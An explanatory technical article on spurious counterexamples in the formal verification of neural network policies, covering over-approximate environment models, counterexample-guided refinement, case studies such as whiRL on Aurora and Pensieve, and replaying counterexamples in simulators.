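# Spurious counterexamples and refinement of environment models in the verification of neural policies

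## Policies, environment models and violations that cannot happen

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system never enters a state its designers want to exclude. For a neural policy, the system consists of the policy itself, a neural network that maps each observed state to an action, and the environment in which those actions take effect, such as a road or a computer network. A verifier can analyse the policy directly because its weights are available, but it has to represent the environment with an environment model, a set of constraints that is nearly always simpler than the real environment. If the model allows behaviour that the real environment cannot produce, the verifier may report a violation that can never occur, which is called a spurious counterexample. Whoever receives one has to recognise it and then change the model to remove the false violation,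 while ensuring that a later proof of safety still applies to the real environment.

Mistaking a spurious counterexample for a real one matters because people act on counterexamples. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) notes that a counterexample can show that a policy needs more training, be added to the training data, or identify when a hand-written rule should override the network. A team that uses a spurious counterexample in any of these ways is correcting its policy for an event that will not happen.

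Only some kinds of verification have this problem. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks whether a policy can choose an unsafe action somewhere in a given set of states, from multi-step verification, which checks whether the policy and environment together can ever reach an unsafe state. Only multi-step verification needs an environment model. Step-wise tools are the most mature, while multi-step verification still lacks standard benchmarks, a gap the survey attributes to the difficulty of modelling dynamics and uncertainty.

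### A car, a wall and one neuron

A very small example is enough to show what goes wrong. A car is x metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. Once a second the policy reads the distance x and picks a braking strength a. Then

x′ = x − v

v′ = max(0, v − a)

where the prime marks the value one second later. These two equations are the concrete environment, the exact behaviour that a proof should cover. The car starts with x anywhere in [9, 10] and v = 4. A collision means x ≤ 0.

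The policy is a network with a single neuron:

a = ReLU(9 − x)

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function. Here the weight is −1, the constant is 9, and the function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into 0. So the car coasts while it is nine metres away or more, and brakes harder the closer it gets within that distance. Working policies have more neurons, mostly between 20 and about 1,500 in the computer systems that Eliyahu and colleagues survey, but many use ReLU throughout.

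A braking decision in this example cannot be judged safe or unsafe on its own. Coasting ten metres from the wall is harmless at 4 metres per second, but at 9 metres per second it leads to a crash, because one second later the car is a metre from the wall, still moving at 9 metres per second, and can no longer brake in time. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a car approaching an obstacle in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, and conclude that a safety argument has to follow the controller and environment together over time.

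### The k-step query

Write s for the whole state, which for the car is the pair (x, v). The verifier needs three conditions. I(s) holds when s is a permitted start state, and B(s) holds when s is bad. T(s, s′) holds when the model allows a move from s to s′ in one step under the policy; T is the transition relation. Eliyahu and colleagues, the builders of a verification platform named whiRL, combine them as follows:

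I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formula describes k states joined by k − 1 transitions, beginning in a start state, with at least one bad state among them. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. If such values exist, it returns SAT (satisfiable) and the values, which describe a complete run, the counterexample. If none exist, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable). The technique is called bounded model checking because it bounds the length of the runs it searches.

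The policy is part of T, so the formula must include a copy of the network for each state. Verifying even one ReLU network is NP-complete, and k copies of a network with n neurons raise the worst-case effort from about 2ⁿ to about 2ᵏⁿ. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore start with a small k and increase it as time and computing resources permit.

An UNSAT result rules out violations only in runs of up to k states. Proving safety for runs of any length requires an invariant, a condition that holds in every start state and that every transition preserves. If no bad state satisfies the invariant, no run can reach a bad state.

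### Why the model is loose, and in which direction

For the toy car, T could be the two equations, but few environments are that simple. Eliyahu and colleagues observe that almost all network verifiers accept only linear or piecewise-linear constraints, which means straight lines, or straight pieces joined at corners as in the graph of ReLU. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so these constraints cannot express it exactly. Often, too, the action does not determine what happens next. For example, a computer that raises its sending rate may or may not meet congestion. Even exact equations would not remove the difficulty. For sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, the question of which states are reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Kresse and colleagues cite this result, which dates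 from 1995.

So the modeller accepts some error, and takes care that it all falls on one side. When T(s, s′) is false, the real environment definitely cannot move from s to s′. When T(s, s′) is true, perhaps it can and perhaps it cannot. A model of this kind is an over-approximation: it contains every real transition and possibly some impossible ones. Let R be the set of real transitions, and let I include every real start state. The argument for trusting a proof then takes two lines:

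1. R ⊆ T, so every real run of k states is also a run of the model.
2. If no k-state run of the model contains a bad state, no real run of k states does either.

This property is called soundness, and it means that anything proved safe in the model is also safe in the concrete environment. The proof is just as certain when the model is very crude.

A SAT result does not prove that a violation can happen, because the run that the solver returns may use a transition that belongs to T and not to R. A single such transition makes the whole run impossible. Kresse and colleagues propagate sets of states instead of solving one formula, and their guarantee is also one-sided. A controller that their analysis certifies up to some horizon is safe up to that horizon under the actual dynamics, but a controller that it fails to certify may still be safe.

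None of this is specific to neural networks. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, a 2003 article by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues about checking chip designs, describes over-approximation as a way to keep the error "one-sided". It contrasts this with under-approximation, which removes behaviour instead of adding it. Any violation found this way is real, but finding none does not prove that none exist. Testing a policy in a simulator is a common example of under-approximation.

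Finding that a counterexample is spurious rules out only that run as a real violation. The same query may have other satisfying runs, and one of them may be real. The policy's safety therefore remains unresolved until someone removes the impossible behaviour from the environment model and runs the solver again.

The number of false runs a model admits depends on how its author simplified it, and even the order of the steps can matter. Clarke and colleagues give an example with a traffic light and a car that may drive only on green, in which they merge some of the values that the variables can take. If they combine the light and the car into one system before merging values, the state "red light, car driving" stays unreachable. If they merge values within each part before combining the parts, which takes much less computation, that state becomes reachable and the safety property fails. Both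 models are sound, but the second loses the connection between the light and the car.

### Verify, test, refine, repeat

The standard response to spurious counterexamples comes from model checking, the automatic search of a system's states for violations of a specification. Model checking has classically been applied to hardware designs, where the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the description. By the late 1990s, engineers were therefore simplifying designs before checking them, mostly by hand and with considerable ingenuity. Robert Kurshan's "localization reduction" had automated part of this work in 1994. It models a few components close to the specification exactly and lets every other variable take any value, with no intermediate level of detail. When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, it restores the exact behavior of some of the free variables.

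Clarke's group wanted finer control. They set out their method in a Carnegie Mellon technical report, *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, in January 2000, and in a conference paper of the same name later that year; the 2003 article is the full account. The title gave the method its acronym, CEGAR. In outline:

1. Build a first abstract model by grouping states. Two states go into the same group if they agree on every condition that occurs in the program and the specification. A true-or-false condition of this sort, such as x < y, is a predicate.
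2. Check the abstract model. If the specification holds there, it holds for the design, and the work is done. Otherwise, simulate the abstract counterexample on the actual design. If the design can follow it, report a real violation.
3. If the design cannot follow it, split a group of states so that the false run disappears, and go back to step 2.

Their smallest example is another traffic light, which cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. The specification requires that the light always eventually turns red again, and it does. Merging green and yellow into one abstract state, "go", turns the real step from green to yellow into a step from "go" to "go", which the abstract light can repeat forever. The checker then finds the run red, go, go, go and so on, which violates the specification even though no real light of this design can produce it. Splitting "go" back into green and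 yellow removes this run.

In larger designs, the hard part is choosing what to split. Clarke and colleagues follow the false run on the real system until it can go no further. The abstract state where it stops contains some concrete states that the run can reach but that have no way onward, and others that have the onward transition but that the run can never reach. Separating these two kinds of state removes the false path, which arose because they were grouped together. There are usually many ways to separate them, and finding the one that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a fast method that gives a reasonable split. They applied it to a Fujitsu chip component with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) and 10,000 lines of code, which two versions of a standard model checker had failed to verify. With 144 of the design's variables abstracted automatically,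 they found a subtle error after three rounds of refinement.

For finite systems of this kind, and for specifications whose violations are paths or loops, the refinement loop always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. This guarantee does not extend to a policy whose state consists of real numbers. *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms* (Tsukada, Unno and colleagues, 2025) describes how the loop can eliminate spurious runs forever when the system is safe but the available predicates cannot express a proof. Verification still usually starts with a coarse abstraction. According to the survey *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026), it can begin with no predicates and add precision only when spurious runs require it. Researchers are still extending the versions of the loop made for neural policies. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural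 Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, adapts one that handled only non-deterministic environments, where several outcomes are possible, to environments where the outcomes have probabilities.

### Simplifying the network is a different matter

Much of the literature on CEGAR for neural networks concerns simplified networks, which are easy to confuse with simplified environments. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, replace a network N with a smaller network N̄, merging neurons so that N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x. If the output of N̄ never exceeds a limit c, then neither does the output of N, which is another form of the inclusion argument. If a counterexample on N̄ is spurious, the method splits a merged neuron and tries again. In most of their tests on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for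 aircraft collision avoidance, this method clearly outperformed the same verifier working on the full network.

Splitting neurons to refine an abstract network does not change the constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. In a k-step query, those constraints encode the environment model by relating each state to the one before it. Even splitting neurons until the original network is fully restored would therefore not remove a run that exists only because the transition relation T allows transitions that cannot happen.

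The other common simplification keeps every neuron and loosens the ReLU function. Suppose the input z of a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the standard replacement, which lets the output lie anywhere between two straight lines. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αz, for some slope α from 0 to 1.

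In the car example, the neuron's input 9 − x ranges from −1 to 9 for positions between 0 and 10. With α = 0, the relaxed neuron can output anything from 0 to 3.6 at six metres, although the true output is exactly 3. A verifier using these bounds would have to include the case where the car does not brake at all at six metres.

Detecting spurious results of this sort takes little computation, because one only has to evaluate the real network at the input in question, without a simulator. The remedy is to treat z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases, since ReLU is exactly linear in each. Li and colleagues add a way of choosing which neuron to split, based on how far the relaxation is from the neuron's true output at the counterexample. In their example, the relaxation is off by 2 at the spurious point for a neuron with inputs from −4 to 4, and by 1 for a neuron with inputs from −2 to 18. They would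 therefore split the first neuron, even though the second's wider range makes it look like the obvious candidate.

Some methods approximate both the policy and the environment. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds a policy abstraction, which bounds the probability of each action within a region of states, and a separate environment abstraction, which gives the region that each action leads to. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) puts the network and the dynamics into a single graph that covers all the time steps, with linear bounds on the nonlinear parts of each. Its algorithm can then either split a neuron or subdivide the region over which it bounds the dynamics. In a combined analysis like this, either approximation may cause a proof to fail, and repairing the proof requires finding out which one did.

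### The car's first false collision

With one neuron there is no reason to simplify the network. The query can contain ReLU(9 − x) exactly, so any spurious run must come from the environment model. Suppose that an engineer knows how position changes but has no figures for the brakes, and writes down only that the car never speeds up and never rolls backwards:

x′ = x − v

0 ≤ v′ ≤ v

The model is sound. ReLU never produces a negative number, so the true next speed, max(0, v − a), always lies between 0 and v. But the constraints no longer include the braking strength a, so the network's output has no effect on the result, even though the query still contains the network.

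Even so, the model is good enough for a short proof. With k = 3 the solver returns UNSAT, because even in the worst case, where the car starts at nine metres and holds a speed of 4, it is still 9 − 4 − 4 = 1 metre from the wall after two seconds. By the inclusion argument, the real car cannot hit the wall in its first two seconds either. With k = 4 the solver returns SAT. In one satisfying run, the car starts at ten metres and never slows down. It passes through positions 10, 6 and 2 and is two metres beyond the wall at step 3.

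The real car cannot do this. From a start at 9 + t metres, with t between 0 and 1, it coasts to 5 + t and then brakes with strength 4 − t, which reduces its speed to t. It then moves to 1 + t and stops at 1, one metre short of the wall, for every value of t. Here are the two runs from ten metres, with the policy's output a at each position. They first differ at step 2, where the car has the same position in both runs but a different speed.

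| Step | Loose model: x | v | a | Concrete environment: x | v | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | −2 (collision) | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

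## Writing environment constraints and finding where they are too loose

The car's false collision occurred because the model had no constraint relating the next speed to the braking strength. Such gaps are harder to notice when the environment is the Internet or a computing cluster. Eliyahu and colleagues applied whiRL to three systems of this kind, and their definitions of T show which constraints are easy to write down and which tend to be left out. Some of the same researchers had already examined the same kinds of system with an earlier tool, Verily, in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019).

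A whiRL user supplies the parts of the k-step query, along with a lower and an upper bound for each of the network's inputs. whiRL joins the k copies of the network into one larger network, writes I and T as constraints on its inputs, and passes the query to Marabou, a solver for neural networks. The constraints may also involve outputs, so the action in one copy can affect the input of the next.

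A state in whiRL contains only the numbers that the network reads. In many computer systems, most of these numbers form a history buffer, a sliding window of recent measurements. If a buffer holds the last three delays, 20, 22 and 25 milliseconds, then one step later it must hold 22, 25 and some new value d. The two copied entries give the solver simple equalities, which rule out impossible successors without excluding any real one. These equalities also shrink the search. A network with three buffers of ten entries each has 30 inputs, so eight consecutive states contain 240 numbers, but at most 30 + 7 × 3 = 51 of them can vary independently.

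### Three systems and their transition relations

Aurora adjusts the sending rate of an Internet connection. Pensieve chooses the resolution of each four-second chunk of a video, and DeepRM decides when to start jobs on a computing cluster.

| System | A state contains | T enforces | T leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Ten past values each of the latency ratio (latency divided by the lowest seen so far), the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets that arrived) and the latency gradient (whether latency is rising) | Each history shifts by one entry; the newest entry reflects the network's output | The new latency and loss measurements |
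| Pensieve | Last bitrate, seconds of video waiting in the playback buffer, past download times and throughputs, available sizes of the next chunk, chunks left | Each history shifts by one entry; chunks left falls by one; the last bitrate and chunk size match the network's output | The new download time and the playback buffer |
| DeepRM | Use of each resource, the jobs in the queue with their durations and needs, the number of further jobs waiting | A scheduled job leaves the queue and takes up resources; after "wait" the queue stays the same and resource use is updated | Which waiting job, if any, fills the empty place |

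In Aurora, the action constrains the next state less than the published description suggests. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the output determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry, but the measurements they list are two ratios and a gradient, none of which is a rate. The latency and loss that follow from a given rate depend on the network link and on other traffic, which the state does not describe. The model therefore allows perfect network conditions after a rate increase of any size.

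Three of Aurora's four properties are liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A finite run violates such a property if it loops without ever passing through a good state. With G(s) for "s is good" and ¬ for "not", the query becomes

I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ) ∧ (sₖ = s₁ ∨ … ∨ sₖ = sₖ₋₁)

Property 2 requires Aurora to eventually raise its rate when conditions are excellent, meaning no packet loss and latency within one per cent of the minimum. whiRL took seconds to find a violation at k = 2, in which the policy keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. The state can repeat while the rate falls because the rate is not part of the state. This run is plausible, since a sender that slows down on an idle link will keep measuring low latency and no loss.

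Property 4 requires Aurora to eventually lower its rate when at least half of its packets keep getting lost. whiRL found no violation up to k = 8. The queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes for k = 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8, and they timed out after 24 hours for k = 9 and 10. Property 3, a safety property, requires Aurora to lower its rate immediately under such losses. whiRL found a violation at k = 1, in which the policy holds its rate steady. Property 1 forbids Aurora from getting stuck at exactly the same rate in excellent conditions, and whiRL found no violation up to k = 10.

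Marabou could not handle Aurora's original activation function, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards. More seriously, *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a competing verifier, traces an error in whiRL's Aurora results to an incorrectly encoded property and reports that the whiRL team confirmed the mistake. A sound T does not prevent such an error, because the solver is still checking the wrong property.

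Pensieve's state includes a count of the chunks left, which falls at every step, so no state can repeat. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore drop the loop condition and look for runs in which the policy behaves badly for k steps. Their first property requires that Pensieve not stream a whole video at the lowest resolution when every chunk arrives faster than it plays. They found violations for every k from 2 to 8, corresponding to videos of 12 to 36 seconds. The second requires that Pensieve not keep choosing higher resolutions when downloads are slow and the playback buffer is nearly empty. They found no violations of this property over the same range, and the checks took from a few seconds to about an hour. They suspect that the training reward, which heavily penalises interruptions in playback, explains the difference.

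For DeepRM, whiRL found violations of three of four properties, all at k = 1. In one, the policy tries to start a job when the cluster is full. A query with k = 1 contains no transitions, so T did not affect these results, and the only doubt is whether the system can reach the violating states. It is unclear which property held, because the paper names property 1, about small jobs on a half-used cluster, but describes property 2, about one large job on an empty cluster.

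DeepRM's T needs checking before anyone uses it with a larger k. It keeps the queue unchanged after a "wait", although the scheduler receives new jobs over time. If a job can join the queue during a wait, T excludes a real transition. The model is then too tight, and a proof based on it could be wrong.

### When two inputs depend on each other

Pensieve's download times and throughputs are two views of the same event:

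chunk size = throughput × download time

Four seconds of video at Pensieve's lowest bitrate, 300 kilobits per second, come to about 1.2 megabits. If a chunk of that size arrives in two seconds, the throughput was 0.6 megabits per second. In general, throughput multiplied by download time must equal the chunk's size. Marabou cannot take this equation as a constraint because the product of two variables is not linear, so Eliyahu and colleagues used only queries that fixed the value of one of the two quantities.

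With the download time fixed at two seconds, throughput is half the chunk size, so the constraint is linear and the two inputs always agree. But an UNSAT answer then covers only runs in which every chunk takes exactly two seconds. It does not cover a run in which a chunk takes 1.9 seconds, so the inclusion R ⊆ T no longer holds for the environment as a whole. Similarly, the absence of violations of Pensieve's second property applies only to the fixed values that the queries used.

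Leaving both quantities free restores the inclusion but allows spurious runs. The solver may then combine a download time of one second with a throughput of 0.1 megabits per second, at which only a twelfth of the chunk would have arrived. Pensieve's first property defines good conditions by download time and playback buffer, not throughput, so a policy that sensibly responds to the very low throughput by picking the lowest resolution would count as violating it.

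### How later encodings handle the environment

Eliyahu and colleagues concluded that designers who want to verify a system should avoid giving its network tightly coupled inputs. A follow-up, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), applied whiRL 2.0 to the same three systems. This version adds ways to prove safety for runs of any length. Work on robots took the design advice further.

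In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues studied the Turtlebot 3, a small research robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network reads seven laser distance measurements, taken 30 degrees apart, along with the angle and distance to the target. The robot can move forward five centimetres or turn 30 degrees on the spot. The turning angle deliberately matches the beam spacing, so after a right turn each beam except the rightmost points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. Six of the seven readings therefore carry over, and one is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by 30 degrees. These constraints are all linear and exact.

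Moving forward has no such rule, because the next readings depend on the shape of obstacles the robot has not mapped. Amir and colleagues therefore limited their multi-step queries to loops in which the robot only turns, either alternating right and left or turning twelve times in the same direction. This narrowed the scope of the queries but let them keep T tight for the behaviour they examined.

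One of their constraints harmlessly excludes some real runs. They scale the angle to lie between 0 and 1, and let it change by 1/12 per turn without wrapping round. When the angle is increasing, a run of twelve states must therefore start between 0 and 1/12. A robot that turns in circles forever passes through that range on every circle, so a query starting there can still detect the loop. Even with these constraints and only 32 hidden neurons, the twelve-step queries usually ran for hours. They accounted for all the timeouts in the study, which made up 9.6 per cent of its 4,680 queries.

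Amir and colleagues also tightened the bounds on single readings. The laser sits at the centre of the robot, so the robot's body keeps every obstacle at least 0.135 metres away from the laser. They therefore raised the lower bound from 0 to 0.135 metres. With the original bound, the solver could have placed an obstacle inside the robot.

More recently, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, removed transitions from the query altogether. Their tool, diffRL, also uses two copies of the network, but the copies represent two similar situations instead of two moments in time. If π(x) is the action chosen for input x, and s is a small change to that input, the tool checks a condition of the form

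f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

where f measures how the action changes and d is the largest change allowed. One such condition says that Pensieve should not lower its bitrate by more than three levels when throughput rises slightly. The input x ranges over whole intervals, so it includes every history within the bounds, whether or not the system could produce it. A proof therefore holds however the system arrived at its state. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that users who get an implausible counterexample should rule it out by narrowing the bounds.

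This removes the need to write T, but the problem of coupled inputs remains. In the Pensieve condition, the measured throughput rises while every other input, including the download times, stays the same. Measurement noise might explain a mismatch this small, but x itself may already contain a throughput and a download time that are far more inconsistent with each other.

Narrowing the bounds has a drawback too, because any proof then covers less of the input space. For a version of Aurora with nine inputs, three solvers all proved three properties when each input was limited to 70 per cent of its range. Together, those limits leave only 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, of the input space's volume. With the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three properties, and the other two ran out of time.

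### A checklist of where looseness enters

The places below all concern the environment, but false runs can also arise when grouping states by predicates obscures which action the policy takes in each state.

1. *Links between variables in the same state.* Pensieve's throughput and download time are the standard example. An encoding that gives each measurement its own interval loses all such links at once. *Canopy* (2024), a method for training congestion controllers that satisfy given properties, represents its histories this way, with one interval per measurement per past step. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, warn that intervals ignore dependencies between inputs and can therefore overestimate the possible outputs dramatically. The symptom is a state that contradicts itself. To find it in a Pensieve run, multiply each throughput by its download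 time and compare the result with the size of the chunk.

2. *Links between one state and the next.* While a chunk downloads for d seconds, the viewer watches up to d seconds of video, and the finished chunk then adds four. A playback buffer of b seconds therefore becomes max(0, b − d) + 4. This rule is piecewise linear, so a solver could accept it, but the published T for Pensieve does not list it. (The paper describes some details informally, so the code may be stricter.) If every chunk takes one second, a buffer of 4 seconds should grow to 7, 10 and 13. The listed constraints also let it stay at 4, where a cautious policy has good reason to choose the lowest resolution. Some of the reported violations of Pensieve's first property could therefore be spurious. Look for quantities that jump, or stand still, without a cause.

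3. *Bounds in place of nonlinear functions.* Instead of fixing the download time, a modeller could enclose the curve between straight lines. For a chunk of 1.2 megabits and download times from one to two seconds, the upper line would join throughputs of 1.2 and 0.6. At 1.5 seconds it allows 0.9 megabits per second, although the true value is 0.8. Such errors are small at each step but can build up: Marzari and colleagues note that reachability analysis based on linear approximations becomes more conservative as the time horizon grows. A typical sign is a query that changes from UNSAT to SAT as k increases, with a run that is slightly wrong at every step and badly wrong at none.

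4. *Free choice in place of probability.* Aurora's T allows heavy packet loss at every step. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of such loss, eight in a row would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, but the solver would treat that run like any other. It would not be spurious in the strict sense, because the real network could produce it. Removing it from T would make the model unsound, so the modeller has to add probabilities instead. Randomness in the policy causes the same difficulty. Amir and colleagues treated their randomised policies as deterministic, and point out that their method can then show that a violation may happen, but not how likely it is. Suspect this source when a counterexample needs the worst possible outcome at every step.

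5. *Hidden state.* The car's policy reads only its distance from the wall, so a whiRL state for the car would contain x and not v. The modeller could then write little more than x − 4 ≤ x′ ≤ x, which allows the positions 10, 10, 6, 6, 2. Here the car stops, covers four metres in a second, and stops again, although it has no way to speed up. The symptom is that the same observation leads to behaviour that only different pasts could explain. In this case a short history solves the problem. If the state also holds the previous position p, the last speed was p − x, and the next position is exactly x − max(0, p − x − ReLU(9 − p)). A fixed window is not always enough. Aurora's latency ratio depends on the lowest latency seen so far, which the connection may have recorded long before the ten steps in the buffer. Policies with memory raise the same difficulty inside the network. Marzari and colleagues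 explain that verifiers usually over-approximate the contents of that memory, and have no test that separates contents a real history could produce from those it could not.

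## Replaying a counterexample in a concrete simulator

An oddity such as a playback buffer that stands still is a reason to doubt a counterexample, but it does not prove that the violation is impossible. Replay can often determine whether the counterexample is real. The user runs the policy in a concrete simulator from the counterexample's start state and compares the simulated run with the counterexample step by step. The simulator has to behave like the environment that the proof should cover. If it also simplifies that environment, a difference between the runs may come from the simulator's simplifications and not from the environment model.

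### From the solver's answer to a simulated run

A SAT answer includes a value for every variable in the query. For the car's four-state query, these include four positions, four speeds and four braking strengths, but only some of them belong in the simulator. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) searches for violations in a learned model of a system and then tests each candidate on the system itself. It defines a trace as a start state together with the inputs and outputs over time. The test applies the candidate's inputs to the real system and measures the resulting outputs. When the system contains a policy, the policy's actions are also outputs, so the policy has to recompute them from the simulator's current state.

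The procedure has six steps:

1. Extract the start state, the action at each step and the environment's choices. An environment choice is a value that the real environment could settle in more than one way, such as whether a packet gets lost. Check that the start state satisfies I.
2. Evaluate the network outside the solver on every state in the counterexample, and compare the results with the solver's actions.
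3. Set the simulator to the start state.
4. Run the policy, imposing the environment's choices from the counterexample where the simulator permits.
5. Compare the complete states after every step.
6. Record the first difference, with the state and action just before it.

Step 2 catches errors unrelated to the environment. Marabou, the solver behind whiRL, includes a routine that evaluates a network without the solver, using the standard file format ONNX, and another that measures the difference between this result and the solver's. If the difference is large, the solver has analysed a different function from the one the policy computes, and tightening the environment model will not help.

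The user also has to decide which network to run, since the verified network may differ from the deployed one. Eliyahu and colleagues verified a retrained version of Aurora. They also changed Pensieve and DeepRM to take a single action in each state, whereas the original networks output a probability for each action. Replaying the verified network tests the environment model. A second replay with the deployed network then shows whether the violation matters in practice, but if its result differs from the first, the change of policy alone may be the cause.

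Step 4 requires care because a value that the model leaves free may not be free in the concrete environment. The car's loose model lets the next speed take any value from 0 to v, but in the concrete environment the speed follows from the brakes, so the replay has no choice of speed to impose. A user who reset the speed to 4 after every step would reproduce the collision without learning whether it can happen in the concrete environment.

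### Replaying the car's collision

The car's two runs from ten metres are identical until it is six metres from the wall, where the network outputs a braking strength of 3. Then they part:

model: (6, 4) → (2, 4)

simulator: (6, 4) → (2, 1)

The first difference is therefore the speed after the second step, which is 4 in the model and 1 in the simulator. The position and action agree up to that point, so the fault must be in the constraint on the next speed.

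The safety property involves only x, so a user might compare only positions. That user would notice the difference one step later, when the model's car is at −2 and the simulator's car is at 1, and would then suspect the equation x′ = x − v, which is exact.

After the first difference, the two runs start each step from different states, so later differences are harder to interpret. It helps to set the simulator to each state of the counterexample in turn and take a single step. From (2, 4), the real car moves to (−2, 0), which is a collision. The crash at the end of the counterexample would be real if the car could be two metres from the wall at that speed, but the transition that brought it there cannot happen.

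### Three verdicts

The verdict is *confirmed* when the simulator, running the real policy with environment choices that can occur, reaches a bad state from a permitted start state. The simulated run does not have to match the counterexample. If it departs at step 2 and the car still crashes, the policy has a real fault.

The verdict is *not reproduced* when the user could set everything the counterexample specifies and the run stayed clear of every bad state by more than rounding error. The counterexample is then spurious. The braking car gets this verdict because it stops one metre from the wall.

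All other counterexamples are *undetermined*. The user may have been unable to set part of the start state or an environment choice in the simulator, the outcome may depend on the last few digits of a number, or the violation may be infinitely long. These counterexamples need their own label because people easily file them as "not reproduced" and dismiss violations that could be real.

A replay is more useful if it records how close the run came to a violation as well as the verdict. Kötz and colleagues compute a robustness value, which is positive when a run satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it. For the car, the smallest distance to the wall shows how close the run came. A value of 1 leaves no doubt about the verdict, but with a value of 0.0000001 the arithmetic would need checking.

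### Rounding and near-ties

Solvers that use floating-point arithmetic usually accept solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount. Such a solver might report a collision at x = 0.0000001, where the simulator finds none. It might also return a start position of 8.9999999 when the start condition requires at least 9.

The organisers of the annual competition for neural network verifiers also have to check whether a reported input really causes a violation, although most of the competition's problems concern a network without an environment. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another because the hardware rounded differently. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance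 of 10⁻⁶.

As a side effect, the tolerance raised the number of answers scored as incorrect in the main track from 62 to 495 and lowered the number of correct UNSAT answers by the same 433. A counterexample that passes only because of the tolerance contradicts every UNSAT answer to the original problem. A single tool accounted for 382 of the 433 changed answers.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe stricter rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ignore a tool's reported outputs and recompute them from its inputs with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks. The inputs must satisfy the specification exactly. If the recomputed outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. If they violate it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but its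 counterexample does not overrule another tool's UNSAT answer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still change category with the numerical details.

The same approach suits replay. A start state should satisfy I exactly, even if the user has to move it slightly and run the policy again. A violation that depends on a tolerance should count as undetermined.

Rounding matters most when a policy chooses among discrete actions. The version of Pensieve that Eliyahu and colleagues verified picks the resolution with the highest score. If two scores agree to seven digits, adding the same numbers in a different order can change which one is higher. The policy then requests a chunk of a different size, and the two runs diverge from that step on. When the output is continuous, like the car's braking strength, a rounding error changes the next state only slightly.

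One of whiRL's published counterexamples lies on such a boundary. Aurora's third property requires a negative output under heavy packet loss, and in the counterexample the network outputs 0. If another machine computed −10⁻⁹ for the same input, the policy would lower its rate very slightly and satisfy the property.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately exploited this sensitivity by building networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its floating-point operations. The networks misled every verifier tested. Even without such a detector, an ordinary policy's choice can depend on these details when its top actions have nearly equal scores. The replay should therefore use the same software and hardware as the deployed policy.

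A user can also make the query require a clearer violation. In the car's query, x ≤ −0.01 can replace x ≤ 0. For a policy that picks the action with the highest score, the query can require the chosen action's score to exceed every other score by at least 0.001. If the solver returns SAT, the new counterexample is much less likely to depend on rounding. If it returns UNSAT, the original counterexample remains undetermined, because the stricter query excludes the close cases. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that their findings may motivate research into counterexamples that hold across different hardware.

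### Start states and choices that the user cannot set

A simulator usually needs more than the network's inputs, which are all that a whiRL state contains. To simulate Aurora's connection, it needs the link's capacity, its basic delay, the packets already queued and the current sending rate, in addition to the 30 ratios and gradients. There may be many combinations of these additional values that produce the same 30 numbers, or there may be none. Eliyahu and colleagues let Aurora start in any state within the input bounds, so the query doesn't ensure that a real connection could have produced the starting history.

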